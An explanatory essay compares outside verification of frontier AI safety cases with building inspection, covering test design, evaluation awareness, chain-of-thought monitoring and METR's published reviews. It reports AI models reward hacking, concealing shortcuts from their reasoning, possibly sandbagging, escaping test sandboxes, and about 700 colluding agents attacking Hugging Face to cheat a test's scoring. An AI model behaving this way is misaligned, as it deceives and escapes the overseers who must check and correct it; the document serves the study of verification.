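The chance of at least one success is about 18 percent for ten attempts and about 87 percent for a hundred. The developer, who stopped at ten, would probably record a failure. An attacker who made a hundred attempts would probably succeed, unless the failed ones led to their detection. An attacker might also raise the score by connecting the model to better tools or finding better instructions for it. Some models may also recognize a test and do worse on purpose.

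The last statement would remain uncertain even if the developer did everything else well. A model that can't complete a break-in alone might still save a skilled criminal a week of work. The developer also chose the 10 percent limit, and may have had good reasons for it or may have picked it only because it is a round number.

A verifier who did only the conformity checks could pass this safety case without making a mistake. The report would be accurate but would not address whether the safety case itself is sound, just as an accurate inspection report on the Hyatt rods would not have addressed whether the approved design was strong enough.

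In principle, a standard could turn the adequacy checks into conformity checks. It could name the tasks, require a hundred attempts at each and set the limit at 5 percent, and a verifier would then only have to compare the developer's work with those requirements. ACI 318 can do much the same for concrete because engineers have tested many cylinders and beams to failure and know fairly well how cylinder strength relates to beam strength. AI has no comparable record connecting test scores to successful attacks, and the models would have changed by the time anyone assembled one.

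Experts also disagree about whether such a standard is desirable. Clymer and colleagues suggested turning the arguments in safety cases into hard standards. Feakins and colleagues think this defeats the purpose of safety cases, which belong to a style of regulation that sets goals and lets each company argue how it meets them. They are right that a fixed standard could go out of date quickly. But giving developers more freedom to argue their own cases makes a verifier's job less like a special inspector's.

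### Checking compliance or judging the risk

The two main proposals for what a verifier should do differ in the same way. In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Homewood and colleagues propose that an outside party check whether a developer is following its own safety framework. They expect this to improve compliance and to reassure people inside and outside the company. The drawbacks they foresee include leaks of sensitive information, extra expense and damage to the developer's reputation. They describe minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive versions of each part of the review, including which information the reviewer may use and how the findings could guide decisions about development and release.

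Fathom, a US nonprofit, proposes a broader role for verifiers. The government would state which outcomes it wants and license independent verification organizations (IVOs) to test for them. An IVO would judge whether a system's risks were acceptably low, and would not have to use the developer's framework as its standard.

Reviewers can start compliance review now, using documents that already exist. In the invented cyber case, they would check whether the developer tested the right model, ran the tests as described, and kept to its own 10 percent limit. They would not check whether the limit or the tasks made sense, so a developer with an undemanding framework would find it easy to pass.

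Real frameworks can be vaguer than the invented one. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, the company doesn't release a model with "High" capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized." An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation. A compliance reviewer could confirm that the group met, made a recommendation and received an answer. But deciding whether the risks were sufficiently minimized would require the reviewer to judge the risks, which a compliance review was supposed to avoid.

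A framework can also become obsolete while everyone is complying with it. In August 2026, after an unreleased model got into outside systems during internal cyber testing, OpenAI acknowledged that its safety rules were out of date and began rewriting them, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported. If a reviewer had found perfect compliance that June, the finding could have been correct, but the public would have learned very little from it about what was coming.

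An IVO that judged the risk for itself could have questioned the rules earlier. But if it read a safety case closely and took the facts in it on trust, it could approve an excellent argument about a model that the developer had since changed. So it would also need to do the conformity checks, or rely on someone who had done them.

The more serious problem is that an IVO might not know how to judge the risk. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He expects decisions to rest on unprincipled judgment under heavy pressure to let development continue, so companies would carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval." Without agreed criteria, auditors could also treat one company more leniently than another for reasons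 unrelated to safety.

Westover opposes a system in which companies keep building unless auditors reject their safety cases, and would rather slow development in other ways. His argument is stronger against treating an IVO's approval as equivalent to a certificate of occupancy than against outside judgment in general. An IVO that can't prove a model safe might still notice that the tests left out half the threat, and a developer would find that hard to dismiss.

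He also points out that a review of whether a release is dangerous can miss other dangers. Thieves could steal a model that the company never intended to release, or the methods for making it. A compliance reviewer would examine security only as far as the framework covered it, and an IVO would examine it only if the government had listed security among the outcomes.

### Whether any standard supplies pass marks

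No existing standard seems to do for frontier AI what ACI 318 does for concrete. OpenAI cites ISO 42001, an international standard, among the influences on its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Like a steel fabrication shop's quality manual, ISO 42001 covers how an organization manages its work, including whether it assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and keeps records. An auditor can check all of that, but the standard doesn't set a limit comparable to the required strength of a weld, such as a test score above which a model is too dangerous to release.

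Developers' own frameworks contain thresholds, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber ability, which the company applied to Astra after gathering evidence and running tests. But this threshold describes what a model can do, so somebody has to decide whether the evidence matches it. Crossing it means the developer needs stronger safeguards, but the threshold doesn't specify how strong they have to be, which is the number a verifier would most want.

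In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would work with other frontier developers on voluntary standards. It also supported four California bills, including one on the infrastructure for independent safety assessments and another on standards for AI auditors. Standards for auditors could settle who is fit to judge a safety case and how they should behave, without settling what a good safety case contains.

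OpenAI later proposed shared checks that every leading developer would have to pass before building more capable models. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, the company wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not yet specify the threshold that would trigger this check, or what a developer would have to show to pass it.

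## What an inspector can see and measure

Premise 2 says that the inspector can see the work and measure it against pass marks. Even if AI had good pass marks, they would be useful only with measurements that people could trust. A test on a weld or a concrete cylinder is informative because:

- The inspector knows the material. The steel has a stated grade, and the concrete has a stated mix.
- The method is standard, so a result of 4,000 psi means the same thing in Ohio as in Texas.
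- The sample represents the whole. The concrete in the cylinder came off the same truck as the concrete in the floor.
- The specimen does not react. A weld has the same cracks whether or not a technician is looking for them.

In some ways an AI model is a better test specimen than concrete. The concrete cylinder only represents the floor, and testing destroys the cylinder. A model is a file of numbers that the developer can copy exactly, so a verifier can test the same model that customers will use, thousands of times, without damaging it. The developer can also save copies from each stage of training.

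### The tested model and the released one

A verifier can identify a model file by its hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from the file. Changing a single number in the file changes the hash. The verifier records the hash of the model they tested, then compares it with the hash of the file on the servers that handle customers' requests.

The two hashes can differ for innocent reasons. Developers often compress a model to run it more cheaply, which changes the hash but may hardly affect how the model behaves. The verifier would have to repeat some of the tests on the compressed version to find out how much its behavior changed.

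Matching hashes can also mislead, because the model is only part of the system customers use. Brundage and colleagues list many of the other parts, including standing instructions, filters, tools, memory, and rules that send some requests to a different model. A developer who relaxes a filter or adds a tool can change the risk considerably without changing the model file. The verifier therefore also needs a record of these settings and a way to learn when they change.

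Someone with only a customer's access can't calculate a hash. They could put the same questions to the tested model and the released service and compare the answers statistically. This would probably reveal a large change, but it could easily miss one that affects only rare requests.

Developers also keep models that customers never see, such as research versions, previews for partners, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit could find the flagship product well controlled and miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company. Unlike a special inspector, who can count the beams on the drawings, an AI verifier may not know how many models there are.

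### Tools, time and budget

To carry out a long task, a language model needs a harness, which is software that gives it instructions and tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry after a mistake. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) explains how much the harness can affect a result. The company's GPT-5.5 model did better on simulated cyberattacks when the harness preserved important details as a session grew longer, so a tester who left out that feature would have underestimated the model.

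The budget matters too, and developers measure it in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, raised the budget on one set of cyber tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still improving at the largest budget.

If a laboratory's crushing machine reaches its maximum force before a concrete cylinder breaks, the laboratory learns that the concrete is at least that strong, which is all the engineer needs to know. A cyber test that runs out of budget also gives only a minimum, in this case for the model's ability. That is little help to a safety case that relies on the model's lack of ability, because such a case needs a maximum.

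Scores can also be too high. METR estimates a model's "time horizon," the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Other errors come from impossible tasks, answers the model saw in training, and refusals that a tester mistakes for inability.

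OpenAI recommends different setups for different claims. To compare two models, testers should keep the tools and budget the same. To find out what a model can do, they should use the strongest setup a capable user might build. To test safeguards, they should mount the strongest credible attack. A single standard method, like the one for concrete cylinders, would therefore suit comparisons but tend to understate danger.

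The company also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. If an attempt costs $5 and works 2 percent of the time, an attacker will need 50 attempts on average and spend $250, which is cheap for a break-in despite the low success rate.

It is a little awkward for a developer to advise outsiders on how to test its own models, but most of this advice would make the tests harder to pass, and it gives a verifier a useful list of things to demand from any report. Public bodies have begun to write similar guidance. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network concerned with AI measurement, published a best-practice document for third-party evaluators that builds on NIST AI 800-2, a US document. It takes evaluators through their work in order, starting with how to choose their tests, but it is far from a fixed procedure that two laboratories could follow and expect to get the same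 number.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a verifier tries n times to make a model do something dangerous, and it never does. The model might still fail occasionally. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)^n

To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for p:

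p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the verifier would see at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. For a service that people use ten million times a day, that rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. The true number could be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't establish that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 30 million trials without a failure. If the verifier had seen one failure in the 3,000 trials, the bound would be about 1 in 630.

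Concrete inspectors need far fewer tests, partly because each cylinder test measures the concrete's strength. A result of 4,250 psi exceeds a 4,000 psi requirement by 250 psi, and engineers know roughly how much strength varies from one batch to the next. A clean trial shows only that the model passed, not how close it came to failing. Engineers also design buildings with a safety margin, so slightly weak concrete rarely causes a collapse.

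The 3/n bound holds only if the trials are independent. A tester might reach 3,000 trials by asking 300 questions ten times each. If the model answers each question much the same way every time, the tester learns little more than 300 trials would show, and the bound is closer to 1 in 100.

The trials must also resemble real use. Ordinary customers' questions are a poor sample for estimating what an attacker can do, because attackers look for requests that work and repeat them. When experts at the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, they found what OpenAI calls a universal jailbreak, a single pattern of attack that worked across all the kinds of malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. A model could have a tiny failure rate over a million ordinary conversations and still fail nearly every time for someone who knew such a pattern.

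### A specimen that can recognize the test

In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model can learn to tell a test from real use without anyone intending it. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models. They collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model to say which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1.

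The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models tested from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored higher than the same company's older models. Newer models have come out since, so the best score today is probably higher.

These models read finished records and answered a direct question. A model in the middle of a task might never consider whether the task is a test, or might consider it without changing its behavior. Li and colleagues measured only the ability to recognize a test, which they distinguish from the tendency to act on that recognition.

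Some evidence about whether models recognize tests comes from what they write while they work. In 2025, Anthropic reported that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. A model can suspect a test without mentioning it, so these figures are minimums for how often it did.

A model that recognizes a test could behave better than usual because it expects to be judged, or worse because it believes nothing in the test is real. It could also hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

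Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, checked whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately underperform. It told the model, in effect, that a high score might lead the developer to remove the ability being tested or block the release. The model still scored 99.6 to 100 percent. But when Apollo read the model's reasoning, 52 percent of these samples showed moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control group. The model may have answered correctly because it was honest or because it suspected a test.

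A verifier could replace the tests that models recognize most easily, which Li and colleagues designed their benchmark partly to identify. Testers can also start from a real conversation, delete the last few replies and have the model write new ones, but this has limited benefit. Every model that judged the records rated those written by Claude models as more like real use, and a difference between model families remained even after the researchers replaced the last nine messages.

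Researchers with access to models' internal workings have found patterns of activity that correspond to recognizing a test. Several groups have shown that suppressing or strengthening these patterns changes how the model behaves. A verifier with the same access, which a public interface doesn't provide, could suppress the patterns and see whether the model becomes more dangerous.

### The model's written reasoning

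Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This record is often a verifier's only direct evidence of why a model did something. Apollo's caution about GPT-5.5 came from reading it. But developers can make the record unreliable by training on it, even by accident.

In October 2026, Google described a training run in which this seems to have happened. As Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly looking at the model's written reasoning too. The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. Over the course of training:

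- words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less common in the reasoning;
- features of the solutions that are typical of shortcuts became 26 percent more common;
- the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

A verifier who read only the model's reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking when it was growing. The verifier would have missed about 11 of every hundred shortcuts at the start of training and about 36 at the end.

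The run was small, and Google did not use it for any model it released. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. The result also fits an earlier paper, *CoT Monitoring*, which reported in March 2025 that mild pressure on a model's reasoning could improve its behavior, but that too much taught the model to hide its intentions and keep cheating.

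The reasoning is still worth reading, since even at the end the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. But before relying on it, a verifier has to check the developer's training code and records for anything that rewarded or penalized what the model wrote in it. This could be a good conformity check, because a developer can adopt a definite rule against such penalties and an outsider can look for violations. Google's penalty was an accident, so asking staff whether they had followed such a rule might not have been enough.

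The record could lose its value for other reasons. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test for that ability didn't exist yet. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) says the company's safety researchers are preparing for a time when they can no longer monitor models by reading their reasoning. They expect to rely next on AI control, which means limiting the harm a model could do even if it were trying to cause some.

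### Four levels of access

How much a verifier can find out depends largely on what the developer lets them see. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Each level includes the access of the levels below it:

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | Several versions of the model through an interface, with filters on or off; its reasoning; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
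| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Safety cases, decision records, past incidents, samples of logs, interviews with staff | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with continuous monitoring | The inner workings of every model; records of all computing; any process or decision | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
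| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, assuming that the company may be cheating | Training data, tamper-evident logs, the hardware itself, inspections at short notice | Entirely new ways to cheat; chips compromised before delivery | Several million dollars a year |

The authors call the costs very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 the highest level reached in existing practice. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

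At AAL-1, a verifier can look for dangerous abilities but has to take the developer's word for most other things. It might conclude that three weeks of testing found no sign that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, auditors would repeat some of the developer's own tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one in use, which is enough for most of the conformity checks in a safety case. Ruling out a second, undisclosed model would require AAL-3 and a full account of the company's computing, since training a frontier model takes too much computing to hide easily.

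Some developers have already given an outside evaluator more access than customers get. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a study of risk, along with non-public information such as how their staff used the models.

METR wants more than this for investigating serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR thinks outside researchers should be able to run the models involved, read complete records of what they did, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behavior. Retraining a model without part of its data to see whether the behavior disappears would also help. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

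### The risks of deep access

Every outsider with access to a secret model is another target for thieves. In August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents it had had earlier that year.

In March, a METR researcher put an AI-written app on a personal cloud server, where a bug silently turned off the login requirement. An attacker found the server, asked an AI agent running on it for the key to its model account, and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of computing that a developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use a lot of computing and often produce strange errors. The key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to anything sensitive.

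The May incident came closer to what developers fear. Hackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models began probing METR's systems and trying to trick its staff. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to search a database that was meant to hold only data from non-sensitive models, but somebody had included sensitive output by mistake. The hackers tried the exposed page in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw, which an independent researcher reported first.

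METR believes that nobody stole sensitive information in either case, though the safety of the data in May depended partly on who happened to find the flaw. METR has since hired a head of security, separated its public systems from its internal ones and started watching for unusual use of its keys.

Testing can also cause harm. To find out what a model can do, evaluators often run it without its usual safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes three incidents in which Claude models running this way got into real computer systems, after an outside company's test environment accidentally let them reach the internet. OpenAI (2026) reported on August 4 that models had gone beyond the intended limits of tests at two of its outside testing partners.

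Developers also have commercial reasons for caution. Auditors who work for several companies could carry one company's methods to another, perhaps without meaning to. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, maintains in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it. This is true, but hardly any advocates of outside verification propose replacing internal work.

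Auditors can get deep access without the developer handing anything over, just as a special inspector examines a building on site. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could work at the developer's offices or on monitored devices, with different people seeing different parts. Companies planning a merger already use similar arrangements to examine each other's secrets. An attacker who broke into the auditor's network would then find much less.

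If auditors work on the developer's premises, the developer might also watch the tests and train its next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments that prevent the auditor from sharing the model with outsiders and the developer from seeing the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software for this with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools, but only on small systems that no customer uses.

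Developers have security failures too. At least two frontier companies have lost research secrets to thieves, and in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped its internal tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Refusing access to outsiders would not have prevented that. The incidents at METR and the testing companies are a good argument for setting strict security rules for verifiers and giving each one only the access a particular check needs. They are a weaker argument for limiting every verifier to what a customer can see, because that would leave the developer's most important claims unchecked.

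### Four models in seven weeks

A special inspector watches construction as it proceeds because some evidence disappears when the next stage begins. In AI, logs and saved copies of the model can preserve much of the comparable evidence if the developer keeps them. The short time before the next model arrives is a bigger difficulty for the verifier.

Google launched Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026, initially for cybersecurity defenders (Riley, 2026, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*). On October 28, it announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, calls the company's strongest model. Gemini 4 Neon followed on November 18, by which time the family also included Hydrogen, making four models in seven weeks. Argon was no longer in the line-up that the programmer Willison (2026) listed that day, from most to least expensive.

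A three-week audit that began the day Argon launched would have ended on October 21, a week before Carbon appeared. An AAL-2 audit, which takes months, would have outlasted the whole series. An auditor could begin before the launch, but only once the developer had a near-final version.

Auditors could instead check the developer continuously and spend less time on each model. Brundage and colleagues propose timing each check according to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine what changes slowly, such as security and who makes the decisions, once or twice a year. A new training run, a release or a serious incident would prompt a separate review. Software would constantly monitor the live service's settings. Each certificate would name the model version, safeguards and form of release it covered, and would lapse or drop to a lower level if any of these changed significantly.

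This resembles the building code's approval of steel fabrication shops. It has a clear advantage for AI because a company's testing procedures and security probably change less from September to November than its models do. A verifier who knew the company could also examine a new model much faster than one new to it.

A shop that made good beams last month will probably make good beams this month, because the steel, the welders and the loads are much the same. But a new AI model may be able to do something no earlier model could, and procedures that worked for earlier models may not detect it. Continuous checks on the developer would therefore have to include some tests of each new model, with longer tests when the model differs enough from the last.

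Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a change in capability should require a new certificate. A model can also become very different after ten small updates, even if no single update seems to justify a new audit. A verifier could guard against this by comparing each version with the last fully audited one, not just with the version before it.

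## What outside reviews of AI safety claims have found

METR's reviews are the published work that comes closest to inspecting a safety case. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR examined several of Anthropic's arguments about the risks from its models, using nonpublic material. It also assessed four companies together and investigated an incident at OpenAI.

In its first three reviews of Anthropic's reports, METR rated each main claim on whether Anthropic presented the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees with it. The last two ratings can differ, because a weak argument can have a true conclusion. METR grades each fault as minor, significant or critical. Only a critical fault would make it reject a report's main conclusion, and it found none in these three. Most of this work is adequacy checking, whereas a special inspector has no form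 for reporting that a design is probably sound but poorly justified.

### Sabotage by Claude Opus 4

The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which were already in public use. Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage from these models was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means that a model acts on its own, against its developer's wishes, in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. For example, it might plant a flaw in the code that trains the next model or deliberately do poor work on safety research.

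Anthropic listed nine such routes to catastrophe and argued that each added little risk. Its general reasons were that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably cover its tracks during them, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

The review ran from August 20 to October 28, 2025. Anthropic gave METR the full report, a draft critique by its own stress-testing team, and samples of test data. METR also asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalized the model for writing about bad intentions in its reasoning.

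Anthropic first replied that the amount of this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. This was probably the review's most useful result. It required METR to know which question mattered and Anthropic's staff to look up the answer, which only they could do.

The correction also weakened the argument. METR thought that the model might have learned to pursue a bad goal without writing about it, and that evaluation awareness might have affected the safety tests more than Anthropic allowed for. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant faults. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, a few of them new, so Anthropic had dealt with at least 11 of the original 23. METR still agreed that the risk was very low.

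Much of this depended on Anthropic's honesty, and a company that wanted to mislead its reviewers would have had a good chance of succeeding. METR wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers to its list, to find out whether they believed the same things. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them privately, but METR managed to interview only one, whose account broadly matched. METR also had no direct way to verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

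### Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6

METR completed the next review faster, three weeks after Anthropic shared a draft of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on February 11, 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. The reviewers had read five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of their questions.

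METR would not endorse one of the argument's four general claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. It expected the model to recognize that many of the test scenarios were artificial. It also knew of minor misbehavior that the tests had missed, which suggested that they might have missed something worse. While measuring the model's time horizon, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5. It warned that it had used different equipment and different checks for cheating with the two models.

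Some of what the reviewers learned privately made the evidence look less tidy than it did in the report. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4 percent of the tasks, and that staff had looked at those and found nothing more worrying in them than in the rest. METR downgraded the fault from significant to minor. In construction, the International Code Council's model agreement requires the inspector's final report to list gaps of this kind.

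Anthropic had also tested how well the model could carry out a secret side task without attracting attention. It told the reviewers that the experiment had problems and that the true score was probably lower than the reported one. This was slightly reassuring about the model, but it made METR slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

The reviewers also recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code, a programming tool, from 10 percent to nearly all of its use. A special inspector may also watch workers install 10 percent of firestops, which works reasonably well because the same crew installs them all in much the same way. A model that attempted sabotage might do so only once, and a 10 percent sample would then have a 90 percent chance of missing it.

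Anthropic revised its report in response to METR's questions and the first version of METR's review, which allowed METR to drop two significant faults and six minor ones from the review. One of the significant faults was that Anthropic had not stated clearly enough which abilities a model would need for sabotage. METR had wanted claims that somebody could test and possibly disprove, which in effect meant asking for pass/fail criteria.

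Opus 4.6 was on sale throughout the review. METR wrote that it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

The third review concerned the same model but a different danger. A model that could do scientific research without people might speed up the development of dangerous technology, including more capable AI. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which came out in May, sets out the argument. It has roughly three steps:

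1. Opus 4.6 can't fully automate AI research, and isn't very close to doing so.
2. AI research is an early proxy for other fields, so a model that can't automate it probably can't automate them either.
3. The risk from automated research is therefore very low.

Most of Anthropic's standard tests could no longer establish the first step because its models had reached the top of the scale, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)."

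Eleven people chose that answer. Three thought the replacement was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more doubtful on reflection. It reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

One of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different," and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50 percent and one did not answer. The missing answer mattered more than one in sixteen suggests, because that person's first response had pointed toward yes. A laboratory would make the same mistake if it lost a concrete cylinder and recorded it as a pass.

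METR had missed this too. Its March sabotage review discussed the same survey and said that all five people had changed their answers to negative ones. METR learned about the missing answer only through further correspondence with Anthropic.

Even 16 genuine answers would have shown very little, because someone who put the chance at 1 percent would tick the same box as someone who put it at 49 percent. If every participant had put it at 40 percent, all of them would have answered "unlikely," but hardly anyone would call a 40 percent chance of replacing entry-level researchers within three months very low. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1 percent or letting participants write in any number.

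The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title named the safety level that Anthropic hoped to rule out, and the key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see." Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw summaries of those conversations and found no sign of strong pressure, but it considered the follow-up a possible source of bias. It also doubted that the employees could judge the matter well, because its own experiments with programmers had shown how hard it is to estimate AI's effect on one's own work.

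The second and third steps had problems that a survey could not fix. For the second step, Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before, say, research on biological weapons. METR thought this was probably true but wanted evidence. The third step left out partial automation. If AI ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction, progress could still become much faster, with many of the same dangers.

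On April 27, METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review. The original covered the risk report as it stood that day, and the updated version covered the report with the corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. They differ less than one might expect:

| Point | Original review | Updated review |
|---|---|---|
| The missing answer counted as a no | Significant fault | Removed |
| The word "modest" left out of the description of the survey question | Minor fault | Removed |
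| The survey's answer options | Significant fault | Significant fault |
| No argument that AI research is a good proxy | Significant fault | Significant fault |
| Partial automation overlooked | Significant fault | Significant fault |
| Does the report's evidence support its conclusion? | No | No |
| Does METR accept the conclusion? | Yes, on other evidence | Yes, on other evidence |

The two faults that disappeared were errors of description. Anybody with the completed forms could have found them through a conformity check, comparing the forms with the report, and Anthropic could correct them by changing a few words. The remaining faults concerned whether the evidence was good enough, and to fix them Anthropic would have needed a better survey or a different kind of evidence. METR recommended reading the original version because it shows the report as the reviewers received it.

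METR accepted the conclusion largely because of evidence that was not in the report. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 suggested that the model couldn't automate research, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that the model had done so in any dangerous field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only the report's evidence. It would also have asked for much more information, and might have graded some of the faults as critical.

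The review began on March 6 and appeared on May 8. By then, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the argument nor the review covered.

### Four companies at once

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews of Opus 4.6 but didn't use it, though METR reworded one point in the March review to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR wanted future agreements to cover only the removal of confidential information, and went further in its next project.

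METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed together the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, including unreleased models. METR could read the full written reasoning of each company's most capable internal models and had information about how the company monitored them. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16, 2026.

METR asked its own question rather than testing an argument that a company had written. It wanted to know whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It looked for means, motive and opportunity, and found that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one very hard to shut down. METR expected that limit to weaken substantially within months.

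None of the companies had the right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small changes for accuracy or to add information. In other respects, the terms favored the companies:

- A company could leave without any public announcement at any time before it approved the use of its confidential information.
- It could remove or anonymize confidential information about itself. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
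- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main findings.
- It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

METR disclosed all this itself and explained that its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It stands by its conclusions. Leaving out a weak and marginal criticism is reasonable in any single case, but if reviewers do it repeatedly, the companies end up looking somewhat better than they should. The companies' right to leave silently is harder to defend, because nobody outside can tell whether a fifth company joined, disliked what METR was finding and withdrew.

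A special inspector works under stricter rules. Defects stay on record even after repairs, and a contractor who dislikes the findings can't withdraw from the inspection.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

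OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate. Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

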